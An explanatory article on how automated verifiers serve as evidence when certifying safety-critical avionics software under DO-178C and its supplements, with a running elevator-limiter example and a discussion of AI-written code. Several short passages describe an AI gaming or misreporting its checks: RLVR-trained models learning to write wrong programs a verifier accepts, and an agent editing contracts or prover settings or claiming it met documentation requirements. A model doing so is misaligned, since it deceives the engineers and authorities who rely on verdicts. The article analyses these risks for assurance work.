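# Automated pass/fail verifiers as evidence in safety-critical software certification

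## What a pass/fail verdict says and what certification asks

A verifier is an automated tool that accepts or rejects a program. Some verifiers run the program on test inputs, some analyse its code without running it, and some check a mathematical proof about it. Engineers have used such tools for decades as one source of evidence alongside human review of the design and the code. AI coding agents are changing that balance because they write software faster than people can read it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) describe a typical workflow in which the agent interprets a specification (the precise statement of required behaviour), writes the program, writes and runs the tests, and reports success. The passing tests then become the signal to release the software. That may be tolerable for a website, but it is much harder to defend for software whose failure could kill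 people, which a public authority often has to approve before use.

### Safety-critical software and the authority's decision

Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, and gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. Code does harm only through the machine it runs, so the label depends on the code's job in a larger system. NASA's *SWE-205*, a page of the space agency's software engineering handbook, ties the label to hazard analysis, the search for ways in which the system could cause harm. A software component counts as safety-critical if it meets at least one of five criteria:

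- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition
- it controls or mitigates one
- it controls safety-critical functions
- it limits the damage once a hazardous condition has occurred
- it detects, reports and corrects a potentially hazardous state

An aircraft's flight-control software might include a small function that limits the elevator angle commanded by the pilot or autopilot. The elevator is the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The function keeps the command within a permitted range, say −25 to +25 degrees, because a larger deflection could overload the tail. This limiter meets two of NASA's criteria because it controls a hazard and can cause one if it goes wrong.

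In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a civil aircraft design is acceptable. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, it issues type certificates for aircraft, aircraft engines and propellers, but not for programs, including verifiers. The applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA the means of compliance, and certify in a statement that it has complied. The FAA must then find that the design meets the requirements, or that other factors make up for any shortfall with an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, it must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. No list of passed checks entails this second finding, because it rules out unsafe features across the whole aircraft. A verifier's acceptance of the limiter can only be a small part of what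 the applicant shows. Aviation's software standards set the terms on which that acceptance earns certification credit, which is the authority's acceptance that a piece of evidence satisfies an objective.

### The assurance case

Engineers in many industries use assurance cases to connect narrow results to broad claims. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which defines an assurance argument as "a reasoned, auditable artifact" that supports a top-level claim and makes the arguments, evidence and assumptions explicit. The paper starts from a claim such as "the limiter does not contribute to any hazardous elevator movement" and splits it into subclaims until each of the lowest ones can be supported with something concrete. *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research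 Software* (2024) notes that a third party, possibly a certification body, can then judge whether the argument and evidence are convincing.

In a small example from Rushby (2017), *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, two pieces of evidence together support the subclaim that testing was adequate: the test results, and a description of how the engineers selected the tests and how much those tests cover. Version records confirm that the tested software is the deployed software. Without those records, the test results are worth very little. Rushby calls such a weakness a defeater, meaning a reason why a step of the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. Proofs have defeaters too, and one of his examples is a theorem prover that might be unsound.

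Certification standards have mostly specified essentially only the evidence to produce, according to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. An assurance case adds an explicit argument and can adapt faster to new techniques, which is useful when the standard's committee never considered the kind of evidence being offered. The usual objection is confirmation bias, because people who write an assurance case tend to look for support for their claim. To counter this, Rushby proposes that several reviewers with different points of view look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, make this adversarial review one of four perspectives on confidence, along with the logical soundness of the argument, a probabilistic assessment and the risks that remain.

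### Four kinds of verifier

The weakest common verifier is a test suite. Each test pairs an input with an oracle, the rule that decides whether the observed output is correct. Suppose a programmer writes the limiter and types 30 where the first line needs 25:

```
limit(a):
    if a > 30 then return 25
    if a < -25 then return -25
    return a
```

In a test suite with the commands −40, −10, 0, 10 and 40, the expected outputs are −25, −10, 0, 10 and 25. This version returns those values, so it passes. But it also sends a command of 28 degrees to the elevator unchanged, three degrees beyond the limit.

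The usual measure of a test suite's thoroughness is coverage. Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests exercise, and requirements coverage is the share of the requirements that they exercise. Under NASA's guidance, assurance staff confirm that safety-critical components have 100% code test coverage, or a risk assessment that explains why this is impossible, and that safety-critical requirements trace to one or more tests. The five tests above run every line of the limiter, take both outcomes of each condition, and include high, low and permitted commands. Coverage is therefore complete in both senses, but the program is still wrong. High coverage is weak evidence that the tests would have found a fault, although low coverage does show that testers left something out. Sion and April cite a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between coverage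 and a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size.

The oracle can also be wrong. Rushby points out that a flawed oracle may make a correct system fail a test, and that an incorrect system may pass because tests sample only some of the possible runs. If the person who typed 30 also believed that the limit was 30, a sixth test at 28 degrees would expect 28, and the faulty limiter would pass it too.

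A static analyser reads the code without running it. A common technique, abstract interpretation, replaces single values with sets of values; in a simple form it tracks the lowest and highest value that each variable can take. For commands from −180 to 180 degrees, such an analyser computes that the last line of the faulty limiter can return anything from −25 to 30, and it reports that the result may exceed 25. It covers every command at once, which no five tests can do, but it is imprecise and can reject a correct program. For example, a programmer might correct the condition to a > 25 but write the value in that branch as a − (a − 25), which equals 25 for every a in ordinary arithmetic. An analyser that tracks only ranges has a between 25 and 180 and a − 25 between 0 and 155, so it computes that the difference lies between −130 and 180 and rejects the program.

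Deductive verifiers go further and check a program against a contract written by its programmer. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract consists of preconditions, which hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. Dafny translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which searches for values that make a formula false. With the result called r and the postcondition −25 ≤ r ≤ 25, the last line of the faulty limiter gives the formula "if −25 ≤ a ≤ 30, then −25 ≤ a ≤ 25". The value 28 makes it false, so Dafny rejects the program. With 25 in place of 30, no such value exists, and Dafny accepts the program for every possible command. Dafny also rejects a program if the solver cannot settle a formula in the time available. The programmer then has to add help, such as a statement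 that stays true on every pass through a loop.

But −25 ≤ r ≤ 25 is a poor specification. A function that ignores the command and always returns zero satisfies it, and an aircraft with that limiter has an elevator that never moves. The mistake is a natural one. Rushby observes that safety requirements often have a negative form (what must not happen) and seldom concern the purpose of the system, so a specification that contains only the safety requirement can leave the purpose out. Adding the clause "if the command is within range, r = a" excludes the constant zero, yet still permits a function that answers a command of 26 degrees with −25, full deflection the wrong way. An adequate specification fixes the result for every command:

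- if −25 ≤ a ≤ 25, then r = a
- if a > 25, then r = 25
- if a < −25, then r = −25

For a function this small, the specification is about as long as the code, and someone with the wrong limit in mind would write the wrong number in both.

The strongest of the four kinds is the proof assistant. A person or a program constructs a complete proof, and a small component called the kernel checks every step against the rules of a formal logic. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain how far users can trust one of these systems, Lean. They used it to determine which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others, which meant settling 22,028,942 ordered pairs. The project had over fifty contributors, who mostly lacked the mutual trust of a small research team. Such trust matters less with Lean because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, whether it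 comes from a stranger, a search program or an AI model. Bugs in the software that finds proofs do no harm as long as the kernel is correct.

The trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be believed, is therefore small, though larger than the kernel alone. Bolan and colleagues replayed their proofs through lean4checker, ran a second checker, lean4lean, to guard against kernel errors, and banned proof methods that depend on Lean's compiler. Lean itself checked only a generating set of 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications, and programs outside Lean derived the remaining millions. Bolan and colleagues also warn that kernel errors that allow false statements to be proved are rare but do exist. A verified proof is also meaningless, they note, if the formal statement of the theorem is flawed, and only human review guards against that.

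### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

A verifier is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it accepts only programs that have the property it checks. It is complete if it accepts every program that has the property. The five-test suite is unsound because it accepted a limiter that breaks the specification. The range analyser is sound but incomplete.

Both terms concern the property checked, which may differ from the requirement, meaning what people need the software to do. A sound verifier that accepts the constant-zero limiter against −25 ≤ r ≤ 25 has made no error, but the result is still a false accept, which is a pass for a program that violates the requirement. A false reject is a fail for a program that meets the requirement.

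The ideal tool would be sound and complete and would always finish. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no such tool can exist for any non-trivial property of program behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For the limiter, suppose a tool V always finishes and accepts exactly those programs that return the right angle for every command. Take any program Q and any input x, and build a new function that runs Q on x, discards the result, and then runs the correct limiter on the command. If Q halts on x, the new function is a correct limiter and V accepts it. If Q runs forever, the new function never returns an angle and V rejects it. We could therefore use V to determine whether any given program halts on any given input. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved no general procedure can solve.

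So every verifier involves a trade-off. Ordinary test suites are not sound, while sound static analysers and Dafny are incomplete, so their users have to accept some false rejects. With Lean, whoever wants the verdict has to find a proof, and the kernel only checks it mechanically. Failure to find a proof shows nothing about the program.

Rice's theorem is about programs in general, but some particular programs can be checked exhaustively. A limiter whose command is a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. If the output depends only on the input, the oracle is correct and each run has a time limit, that exhaustive test is sound and complete. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs grow, since two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations.

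### The chain from verdict to safety

Suppose a verifier has accepted the limiter. The acceptance supports the safety of the aircraft only if four further things are true:

1. The verifier is right. No bug in the kernel, solver or test harness let a bad program through.
2. The specification captures the requirement. The range-only specification, which the constant zero satisfies, breaks the chain here.
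3. The model matches the compiled code and the hardware. A proof may treat angles as the real numbers of ordinary mathematics, while the flight computer uses floating-point numbers, which include a special value, "not a number", that results from operations such as 0/0. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value comes out false. A limiter built from two such comparisons therefore passes it on to the elevator, in spite of the proof.
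4. The requirement is right for the system. A deflection of 25 degrees might be safe at landing speed and destructive at cruising speed, and no check of the limiter against the number 25 can reveal that.

Rushby makes nearly the same division. He considers a system free of faults if the requirements satisfy the customer's intent, the assumptions correctly describe the world, the specification satisfies the requirements given those assumptions, and the implementation satisfies the specification given the same assumptions. A verifier normally checks the implementation, and it can also check the specification if the requirements are written in formal language. The customer's intent and the state of the world are not documents, so a proof cannot cover them. Rushby treats doubt about the verifier itself as an attendant doubt that needs its own evidence, rather than as a separate claim among the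 four.

Sion and April put the idea in symbols, with R for the requirement, S for the specification, W for assumptions about the environment and P for the program. A correct development satisfies

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means, roughly, "guarantees". A verdict bears on P ⊨ S. They conclude that verification against the specification can close only the gap between S and P, and they assign the gap between R and S to human approval and the gap between W and reality to evidence from operation.

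A stronger verifier therefore helps at only some points of the chain. Verifying the limiter in Lean instead of with a test suite removes nearly all doubt about whether the program, as modelled, meets its specification, but it does not show whether 25 degrees is the right limit. It can also add doubt about whether the result holds for the compiled program, because a proof concerns a mathematical model of the program, whereas engineers can run tests on the compiled program in the actual flight computer.

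An assurance case can separate these matters. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (2020) does so for Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure area. The case cites a proof of one security property as evidence that the formal requirement holds, and records who did the proof, when, and with which version of the proof assistant Isabelle. It treats validation, whether the formal requirement is the right one, as a separate, assumed claim, so a reviewer can accept the proof but reject the assumption.

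### What an acceptance is worth in numbers

Even a verifier with few false accepts can pass a worrying share of wrong programs if most of what it receives is wrong. Let c be the share of submitted programs that are correct, t the rate at which the verifier accepts correct programs, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an accepted program is wrong:

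P(wrong | accept) = (1 − c)f / ((1 − c)f + ct)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of submitted programs are correct (c = 0.9), and that the verifier accepts 95 percent of correct programs (t = 0.95) and 2 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.02). Of 10,000 submitted programs, 9,000 are correct, and the verifier accepts 8,550 of them. It also accepts 20 of the 1,000 wrong ones, so 20 of the 8,570 accepted programs are wrong, or about 0.23 percent. With the same verifier, about 2 percent of accepted programs are wrong if half of the submitted programs are correct, and about 16 percent if one in ten is correct.

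Rushby recommends measuring the strength of the evidence separately from the prior odds, by comparing how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of this measure is (t − f)/(t + f) in the present notation. With the figures above, it equals about 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, whatever the value of c. In Rushby's example, which combines testing with formal verification, adding evidence about the quality of the specification behind the test oracle raised the measure from 0.49 to 0.76 but hardly changed the probability of the claim itself.

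At an error rate of 0.23 percent, a system built from 1,000 accepted functions would contain 2.3 wrong ones on average, and the chance of at least one is about 90 percent if the errors are independent. The 0.23 percent figure is not the kind of failure rate for which aviation authorities set targets, because a wrong function fails only when it receives an input that exposes its fault.

The least reliable number in the formula is f, because it varies with the wrong programs the tool is given. The five-test suite rejects every limiter that returns +25 for a command of −40 and accepts every limiter with 30 typed for 25 in the first line, so its f could be close to zero or close to one, depending on which mistakes programmers or models tend to make. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding outputs that an automatic verifier accepts. This can raise c if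 the model learns to write correct programs, and it can also raise f if the model learns to write the kinds of wrong program the verifier accepts.

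## How aviation rules credit a tool's verdict

Civil aviation credits evidence about software mainly through DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that largely matches an FAA circular of the same number, presents DO-178C as one acceptable way to show compliance. An applicant may propose an alternative if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product. Applicants who follow DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies to their software and produce the records to show it. A verifier's pass therefore receives credit only for the objectives it satisfies.

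### Levels, objectives and traceability

The number of objectives depends on the software level, which engineers derive from the worst effect that a failure could have. An elevator command that overloads the tail could destroy the aircraft, so the limiter would be level A. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, gives these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
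|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines "with independence" as requiring verification by someone who did not produce the item. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) also counts 71 objectives at level A. The figures in the independence column are one vendor's tally and are not quoted from the standard.

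The objectives cover several layers of development. System requirements lead to high-level requirements, then to low-level requirements and a software architecture, then to source code, and finally to the executable object code that runs in the flight computer. For the limiter, a high-level requirement might be that the commanded angle never exceeds 25 degrees in either direction. The low-level requirement would be the three-case specification that defines the result for every command.

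Each layer must comply with the layer above and be traceable to it, so that a reviewer can follow any line of code back to the requirement that explains it. According to *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, reviewers also establish that the requirements are, among other things, accurate, consistent, verifiable and compatible with the target computer. A reviewer who compares a low-level requirement of 30 degrees with a high-level requirement of 25 can find the mistake before anyone writes code.

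Testers then run the object code on cases derived from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. Next, a coverage analysis identifies any requirements without tests and any code that no test exercised. At level A, the structural coverage analysis extends to MC/DC, a much stricter criterion than running every line.

DO-178C does not cover whether the software requirements are the right ones. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, notes that this validation belongs to the system processes. Deciding whether 25 degrees is safe at cruising speed is therefore part of those processes. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report no deaths attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous version, DO-178B, appeared in 1992. That safety record is impressive, but it likewise leaves out any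 accident in which the software correctly implemented a bad requirement. It is also expensive to achieve, since they put verification at up to seven times the cost of the other development activities.

### When a tool needs qualification

Most tools on a certification project don't need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains the rule in its non-binding paper *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. The compiler usually doesn't need it because testing the finished application also checks the compiler's output. When qualification is needed, it must show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

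DO-178C sorts the tools that need qualification by three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the applicant also relies on its result to drop or reduce some other activity.
- Criterion 3: the tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the applicant claims credit for that step alone.

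The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 is the most demanding:

| What the applicant uses the tool for | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Verification, with wider credit (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Verification, for that step alone (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

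The same verifier can fall under criterion 2 on one project and criterion 3 on another, depending on what the applicant claims. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, gives the example of an applicant who proves that code conforms to its low-level requirements and then argues that unit tests are unnecessary. Pothon explains that this calls for more rigour at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several verification filters in series, and the applicant is using one to justify removing another.

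### What qualifying a verifier involves

The detailed objectives are in DO-330, a separate document on tool qualification. TQL-1 has 76 and TQL-5 has 14. By Lawford's count, six of the 14 concern the tool's operational requirements and installation, four concern liaison with the certifier, two concern quality assurance, and two concern configuration management.

Suppose a team wants TQL-5 for a prover that will check the limiter. The team first writes down what the tool has to do on this project, for example accept C functions with contracts and report a failure for any function it cannot prove. The team then installs the prover on the computers where it will run and tests it there on functions that meet their contracts and functions that do not, such as the limiter with 30 typed instead of 25. The team must also check that the requirements are complete enough for the credit it claims, and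 review the tool's known bugs for any that matter. The qualification applies only to the system named in the project's certification plan.

None of this requires information about how the developer built the tool. Cofer's drawing of two bars shows a high one that formal methods researchers imagine they must clear and a much lower one that they actually must clear to qualify a verification tool. The lower bar is convenient for applicants, but these black-box tests estimate the false-accept rate only on the wrong programs that somebody thought to try. A prover that mishandles one rare combination of language features could pass them all. TQL-4 adds 24 objectives, for a total of 38, and the applicant needs requirements that describe everything the tool does, some detail of its architecture, and verification that the tool complies.

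NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes qualifications of formal tools as rare and reports a study that the avionics company Rockwell Collins carried out between 2014 and 2016. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues produced a full qualification package for Kind 2, a model checker (a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a model). They also had Kind 2 emit a proof certificate, which a separate checker verified, and showed that qualifying the checker instead of Kind 2 was feasible. Lean and its kernel divide the work the same way. NASA commissioned a parallel study from Kestrel Technology on two other tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. All of these qualifications were simulated, so they show what a package would contain but not whether an authority would accept it.

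### When proof may replace testing

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proof for objectives that they would otherwise meet by review or testing. Brown and colleagues, who belonged to the group that drafted it, described its conditions for doing so in 2010. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, and must describe and justify every assumption behind each analysis. If someone has translated a requirement from English into logic, a review or analysis must show that the formal version is a conservative representation of the original.

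According to Cofer, the soundness condition concerns only the underlying method, and the typical evidence is peer-reviewed academic papers. The committee left the tool's soundness to tool qualification to avoid making the requirements stricter. A faulty tool based on a sound method can therefore satisfy the soundness condition, and the qualification tests have to catch the fault.

The assumptions for the limiter would include the range of commands it can receive and the arithmetic of the flight computer. DO-333 requires separate evidence that the model's assumptions hold on the actual machine. If the proof assumes that every command is an ordinary number, for example, somebody has to show that the software upstream never sends "not a number".

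Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, because a proof does not execute the code. Moy and Ledinot describe the four activities that replace it:

- Cover: the applicant shows that formal verification has addressed every requirement and that every assumption is justified.
- Complete: the requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and the input conditions for all outputs.
- Dataflow: the code has no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs. The limiter's result should depend on the command and on nothing else.
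- Extraneous: the applicant looks for code that no requirement explains.

The completeness check would expose gaps in both the range-only and the three-case specifications of the limiter. The first, −25 ≤ r ≤ 25, fails because it does not determine which output each command should produce. The second passes for ordinary numbers but would fail a check over all floating-point inputs, because "not a number" fits none of its three cases. However, a complete specification with 30 in place of 25 throughout would pass. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding missing requirements, and detecting a wrong number in a complete specification is no easier. In the draft described by Brown and colleagues, an applicant who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage.

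The search for extraneous code must use review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot explain that, for a reason close to Rice's theorem, a practical formal tool would miss some instances, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools.

A proof about the limiter's C source applies to the object code on the aircraft only if the compiler preserved the proved property, and DO-333 requires the applicant to show that it did. Applicants usually do this by tracing object code back to source, which is easier when coding rules ban awkward language features and compiler settings keep the control flow intact. Moy and Ledinot say that the compiler itself is rarely qualified because of the effort involved. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, offers another way. Applicants can also verify object code directly by formal methods. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods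 Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that an additional DO-333 objective about the use of the method then applies.

DO-333, as quoted by Moy and Ledinot, allows formal methods to be "the primary source of evidence" for many objectives. Brown and colleagues wrote that testing would always remain mandatory and would be the primary means of verifying object code. Both statements can hold if proof replaces much of the unit testing while tests on the real hardware continue. Military Embedded Systems reports that proponents of SPARK, a programming language with its own proof tools, have discussed a detailed process of this sort with the FAA and EASA. For levels A and B, EASA's guidance recommends that developers consider run-time protection against errors such as overflow and division by zero, since static analysis alone may not be appropriate.

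### A model writes the limiter and a prover checks it

DO-178C and its companions date from 2011, long before anyone proposed using a language model to write avionics code, so we can only infer from their general rules how they apply to one. Suppose a model writes the limiter from its low-level requirement, and nobody checks the code against that requirement before compiling it. The model's unverified output is then part of level A software, so the model falls under criterion 1 and requires qualification at TQL-1. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives a similar example of a TQL-1 tool, a generator that turns diagrams into level A source code that nobody reviews against the diagrams.

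Conventional code generators can be qualified to TQL-1, although Pothon compares the effort to that for the airborne software itself. Their developers write down every rule by which the tool translates a diagram into code, then verify the rules and their implementation. A language model's behaviour comes from training instead of written rules, and the same request can produce different code each time. It is hard to see what document could replace the translation rules, so qualifying a language model to TQL-1 looks infeasible in practice.

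An applicant can avoid qualifying the model by running a qualified prover on its output, provided that the checks on that output are complete. Cofer proposes the same exchange for ordinary code generators, qualifying a code verifier at TQL-5 instead of the generator at TQL-1. The prover needs TQL-5 if the applicant claims only that the source code complies with its low-level requirements. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify omitting the unit tests, Lawford's example suggests that criterion 2 applies, which means TQL-4 at level A. Pothon notes that if the developer's records do not meet TQL-4, the applicant can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and accept the narrower credit.

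An explanatory note in DO-330, FAQ D.7, discusses a qualified tool that checks the output of an unqualified one. Pothon summarises its concerns, and each of them has an awkward counterpart with a coding agent:

- The qualified tool has to cover the verification objectives that apply to the output, and a prover covers only some of them.
- The applicant has to control the tool's configuration. A prover with its overflow checks switched off will accept more programs.
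- A single error must not affect both tools. If the model also writes the contract, it can put 30 in code and contract alike, and the proof will succeed.
- The unqualified tool must not interfere with the qualified one. An agent that can edit the contract file or the prover's settings can change what the verdict means.

Suppose that all of this is in order and the prover accepts the limiter. By a rough count the pass can satisfy about three of the 71 objectives: that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and, given evidence about the compiler, that the object code complies with them and is robust to abnormal inputs. It may contribute to a few more. It leaves open:

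- whether the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and those with the system requirements
- whether the formal contract is faithful to the requirement in English
- whether the code follows the coding standard and the architecture, and traces to its requirements
- worst-case execution time and stack use, which need the compiled program
- tests of the integrated software on the target computer
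- coverage, or the four activities that replace it
- planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority

DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative to qualifying a single tool, so a team might try to avoid qualification by running several provers and requiring them to agree. The FORGE pipeline, for instance, applies three formal verifiers to machine-written robot controllers. But according to Pothon, a working group that tried to explain how the alternative would work could not reach a consensus. Cofer answers "Probably" to the question of whether either of two cross-checking tools needs qualification, while Lawford reads DO-330 literally and concludes that neither does. An applicant would have to settle this with the certification authority in advance.

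### Does it matter who wrote the code?

On one reading of these rules, the limiter's origin does not matter if it has passed all the required reviews, analyses and tests. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's paper states that a tool that could introduce an error needs no qualification if the project verifies the tool's output independently. DO-178C does not qualify human programmers either, and it requires their code to go through the same checks.

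Ladkin (2025) takes the opposite view in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list of system safety engineers. His "quick answer" to whether code developed by a language model can satisfy DO-178C, or its counterparts for cars and industrial plant, is no. He points to the more than 50 documentation requirements in Part 3 of IEC 61508, the industrial standard, and says a model might hallucinate that it had met them all, but no human would believe it. As far as he knows, none of the standards makes any provision for such code.

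Ladkin's argument is strong against a company that hands the whole job to a model, including the records, but weaker against one whose engineers write and review the requirements, keep the records and use the model only to draft source code. A standard that sets objectives does not need a special provision for each new way of drafting code, and EASA also accepts alternative means of compliance. His evidence is also one expert's knowledge of the standards, given with a caveat.

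The permissive reading has a different weakness, which is that "verified" means more than a prover's pass. DO-178C uses the word for a combination of reviews, analyses and tests, and a prover's pass is one analysis. People would still have to do most of the remaining work, so the model would lose much of its speed advantage. It is also uncertain whether the filters work equally well on code written by a model, since the safety record since 1992 comes from code written by people or by conventional generators. A programmer who knows what an elevator does may notice a strange requirement and query it, though no objective counts that as a filter. A model may also make different mistakes, which would change a verifier's false-accept rate.

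The permissive reading seems right about tool qualification, and Ladkin seems right that nobody should expect easy approval. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, take a position between the two. They classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable its products are. They find substantial benefits, but also a significant development risk where safeguards are missing.

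### Cars and industrial systems

ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and IEC 61508, for industrial systems, both address errors that a tool could introduce or miss. Under ISO 26262, the developer first decides whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected. If so, the developer rates the confidence that the project would prevent or detect the malfunction as high, medium or low. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level (TCL), and TCL1 requires no qualification. IEC 61508 sorts tools into classes T1 to T3. For T2 and T3, it requires an assessment of how far the project relies on the tool and how the tool's failures might affect the executable software, with mitigation where needed.

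The table applies all three schemes to the limiter's model and prover. It relies on Lawford's rough mapping between the standards, which he calls preliminary.

| | DO-178C and DO-330 | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most demanding class | TQL-1 | TCL3 | T3 |
| Model, output unchecked | TQL-1 at level A | TCL3 | T3 |
| Model, errors very likely to be caught | No qualification if the output is fully verified | TCL1, no qualification | T3, with mitigation |
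| Prover | TQL-5, or TQL-4 for wider credit at level A | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks | T2 |

The schemes can classify the same tool very differently. Lawford classified a toolbox that generates code from tables, assuming a typical development process and the most critical software under each standard. He rated it TQL-1 and T3, the most demanding classes in the aviation and industrial standards, but TCL1 under the automotive standard, ISO 26262, because he had high confidence that the rest of the process would detect the tool's errors. ISO 26262 leaves more room to argue that a prover will catch a tool's errors, so it matters more under that standard whether the prover does.

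### What regulators and committees have said

Most of the official work on AI in aviation concerns models that are part of the airborne product. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA and EASA are developing guidance for software that learns from data. The guidance covers model validation, data quality, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after deployment, and the two authorities intend to adapt existing safety principles rather than replace them. Ladkin reports that none of the people he knows who are working on the third edition of IEC 61508 see how a deep neural network could meet Part 3. Many of them are also working on a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, about neural networks enclosed within critical systems.

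Little of this applies to the limiter, because the model that wrote it doesn't run on the aircraft. The aircraft runs a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can read and trace. The limiter has no training data, so there is no need to assess how it behaves on inputs unlike that data.

Code written by AI falls under the general guidance on software and tools from 2011 to 2017, which predates the practice. Ladkin stated in July 2025 that the standards make no provision for it, which does not account for anything either authority has done since. Tool developers also see a gap. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) surveys a model checker of the same name, which has won 43 awards at verification and testing competitions and now works alongside language models, and still lists compliance with safety standards among its open challenges. Under the existing guidance, an applicant with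 a model-written limiter would have to describe the method in the project's plan for software aspects of certification, including which tools it proposes to qualify and for what credit, and persuade the authority to accept it.

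## Proof tools already used in certified systems

An applicant who relies on an automated verifier could at least cite a precedent. Engineers have used proofs in place of some tests on airliner software since 2002, and nuclear suppliers later adopted a compiler with a machine-checked proof. No language model wrote any of this software, but in parts of the toolchain an untrusted program produces a result and a checker accepts or rejects it. The same arrangement has been proposed for coding agents.

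### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus introduced Caveat, a deductive verifier for C programs, for a critical application of the A380. Proof replaced unit testing in that application, and only the design phase and unit verification changed (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006, *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*). According to Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 documents the case.

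*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues) describes the procedure as it stood in 2009. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function in Caveat's logical language. After a programmer writes the function in C, Caveat works out what must be true for the requirements to hold and tries to prove it, with an engineer's help where the automatic proof fails. If the function calls another, Caveat uses a stand-in for the called function.

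Airbus claimed credit for the proofs as evidence that the code met its low-level requirements. This required three supporting arguments. Airbus qualified Caveat by running it on representative cases and checking the results. It also had to show, by further analysis, that the proved properties still held after compilation. Finally, it replaced structural coverage with a demonstration to the authorities, by proof and review, that each function's set of properties was complete.

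Airbus still did a good deal of testing. It kept its integration tests because proving functions one at a time misses errors that arise when one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another provides. It also kept tests on the real computer, partly because a new aircraft often has new flight-control hardware as well as new code. The big test campaigns find defects in both, so replacing tests with proofs leaves fewer chances to find hardware faults.

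By 2018 Airbus was deploying a broader process on two medium-sized projects. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) explain in *Formalise to automate* that every function is either proved or tested, and a configuration file records which. About 90 percent of the code was suitable for proof, and about 90 percent of the proofs were automatic once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants, as engineers must also do for Dafny. Brahmi and colleagues expected the process to halve the cost of design and unit verification, short of the 75 percent cut Airbus wanted, but they had no definite measurements yet. Moy and Ledinot also report savings at Airbus and Dassault, mainly on activities that engineers repeat during maintenance.

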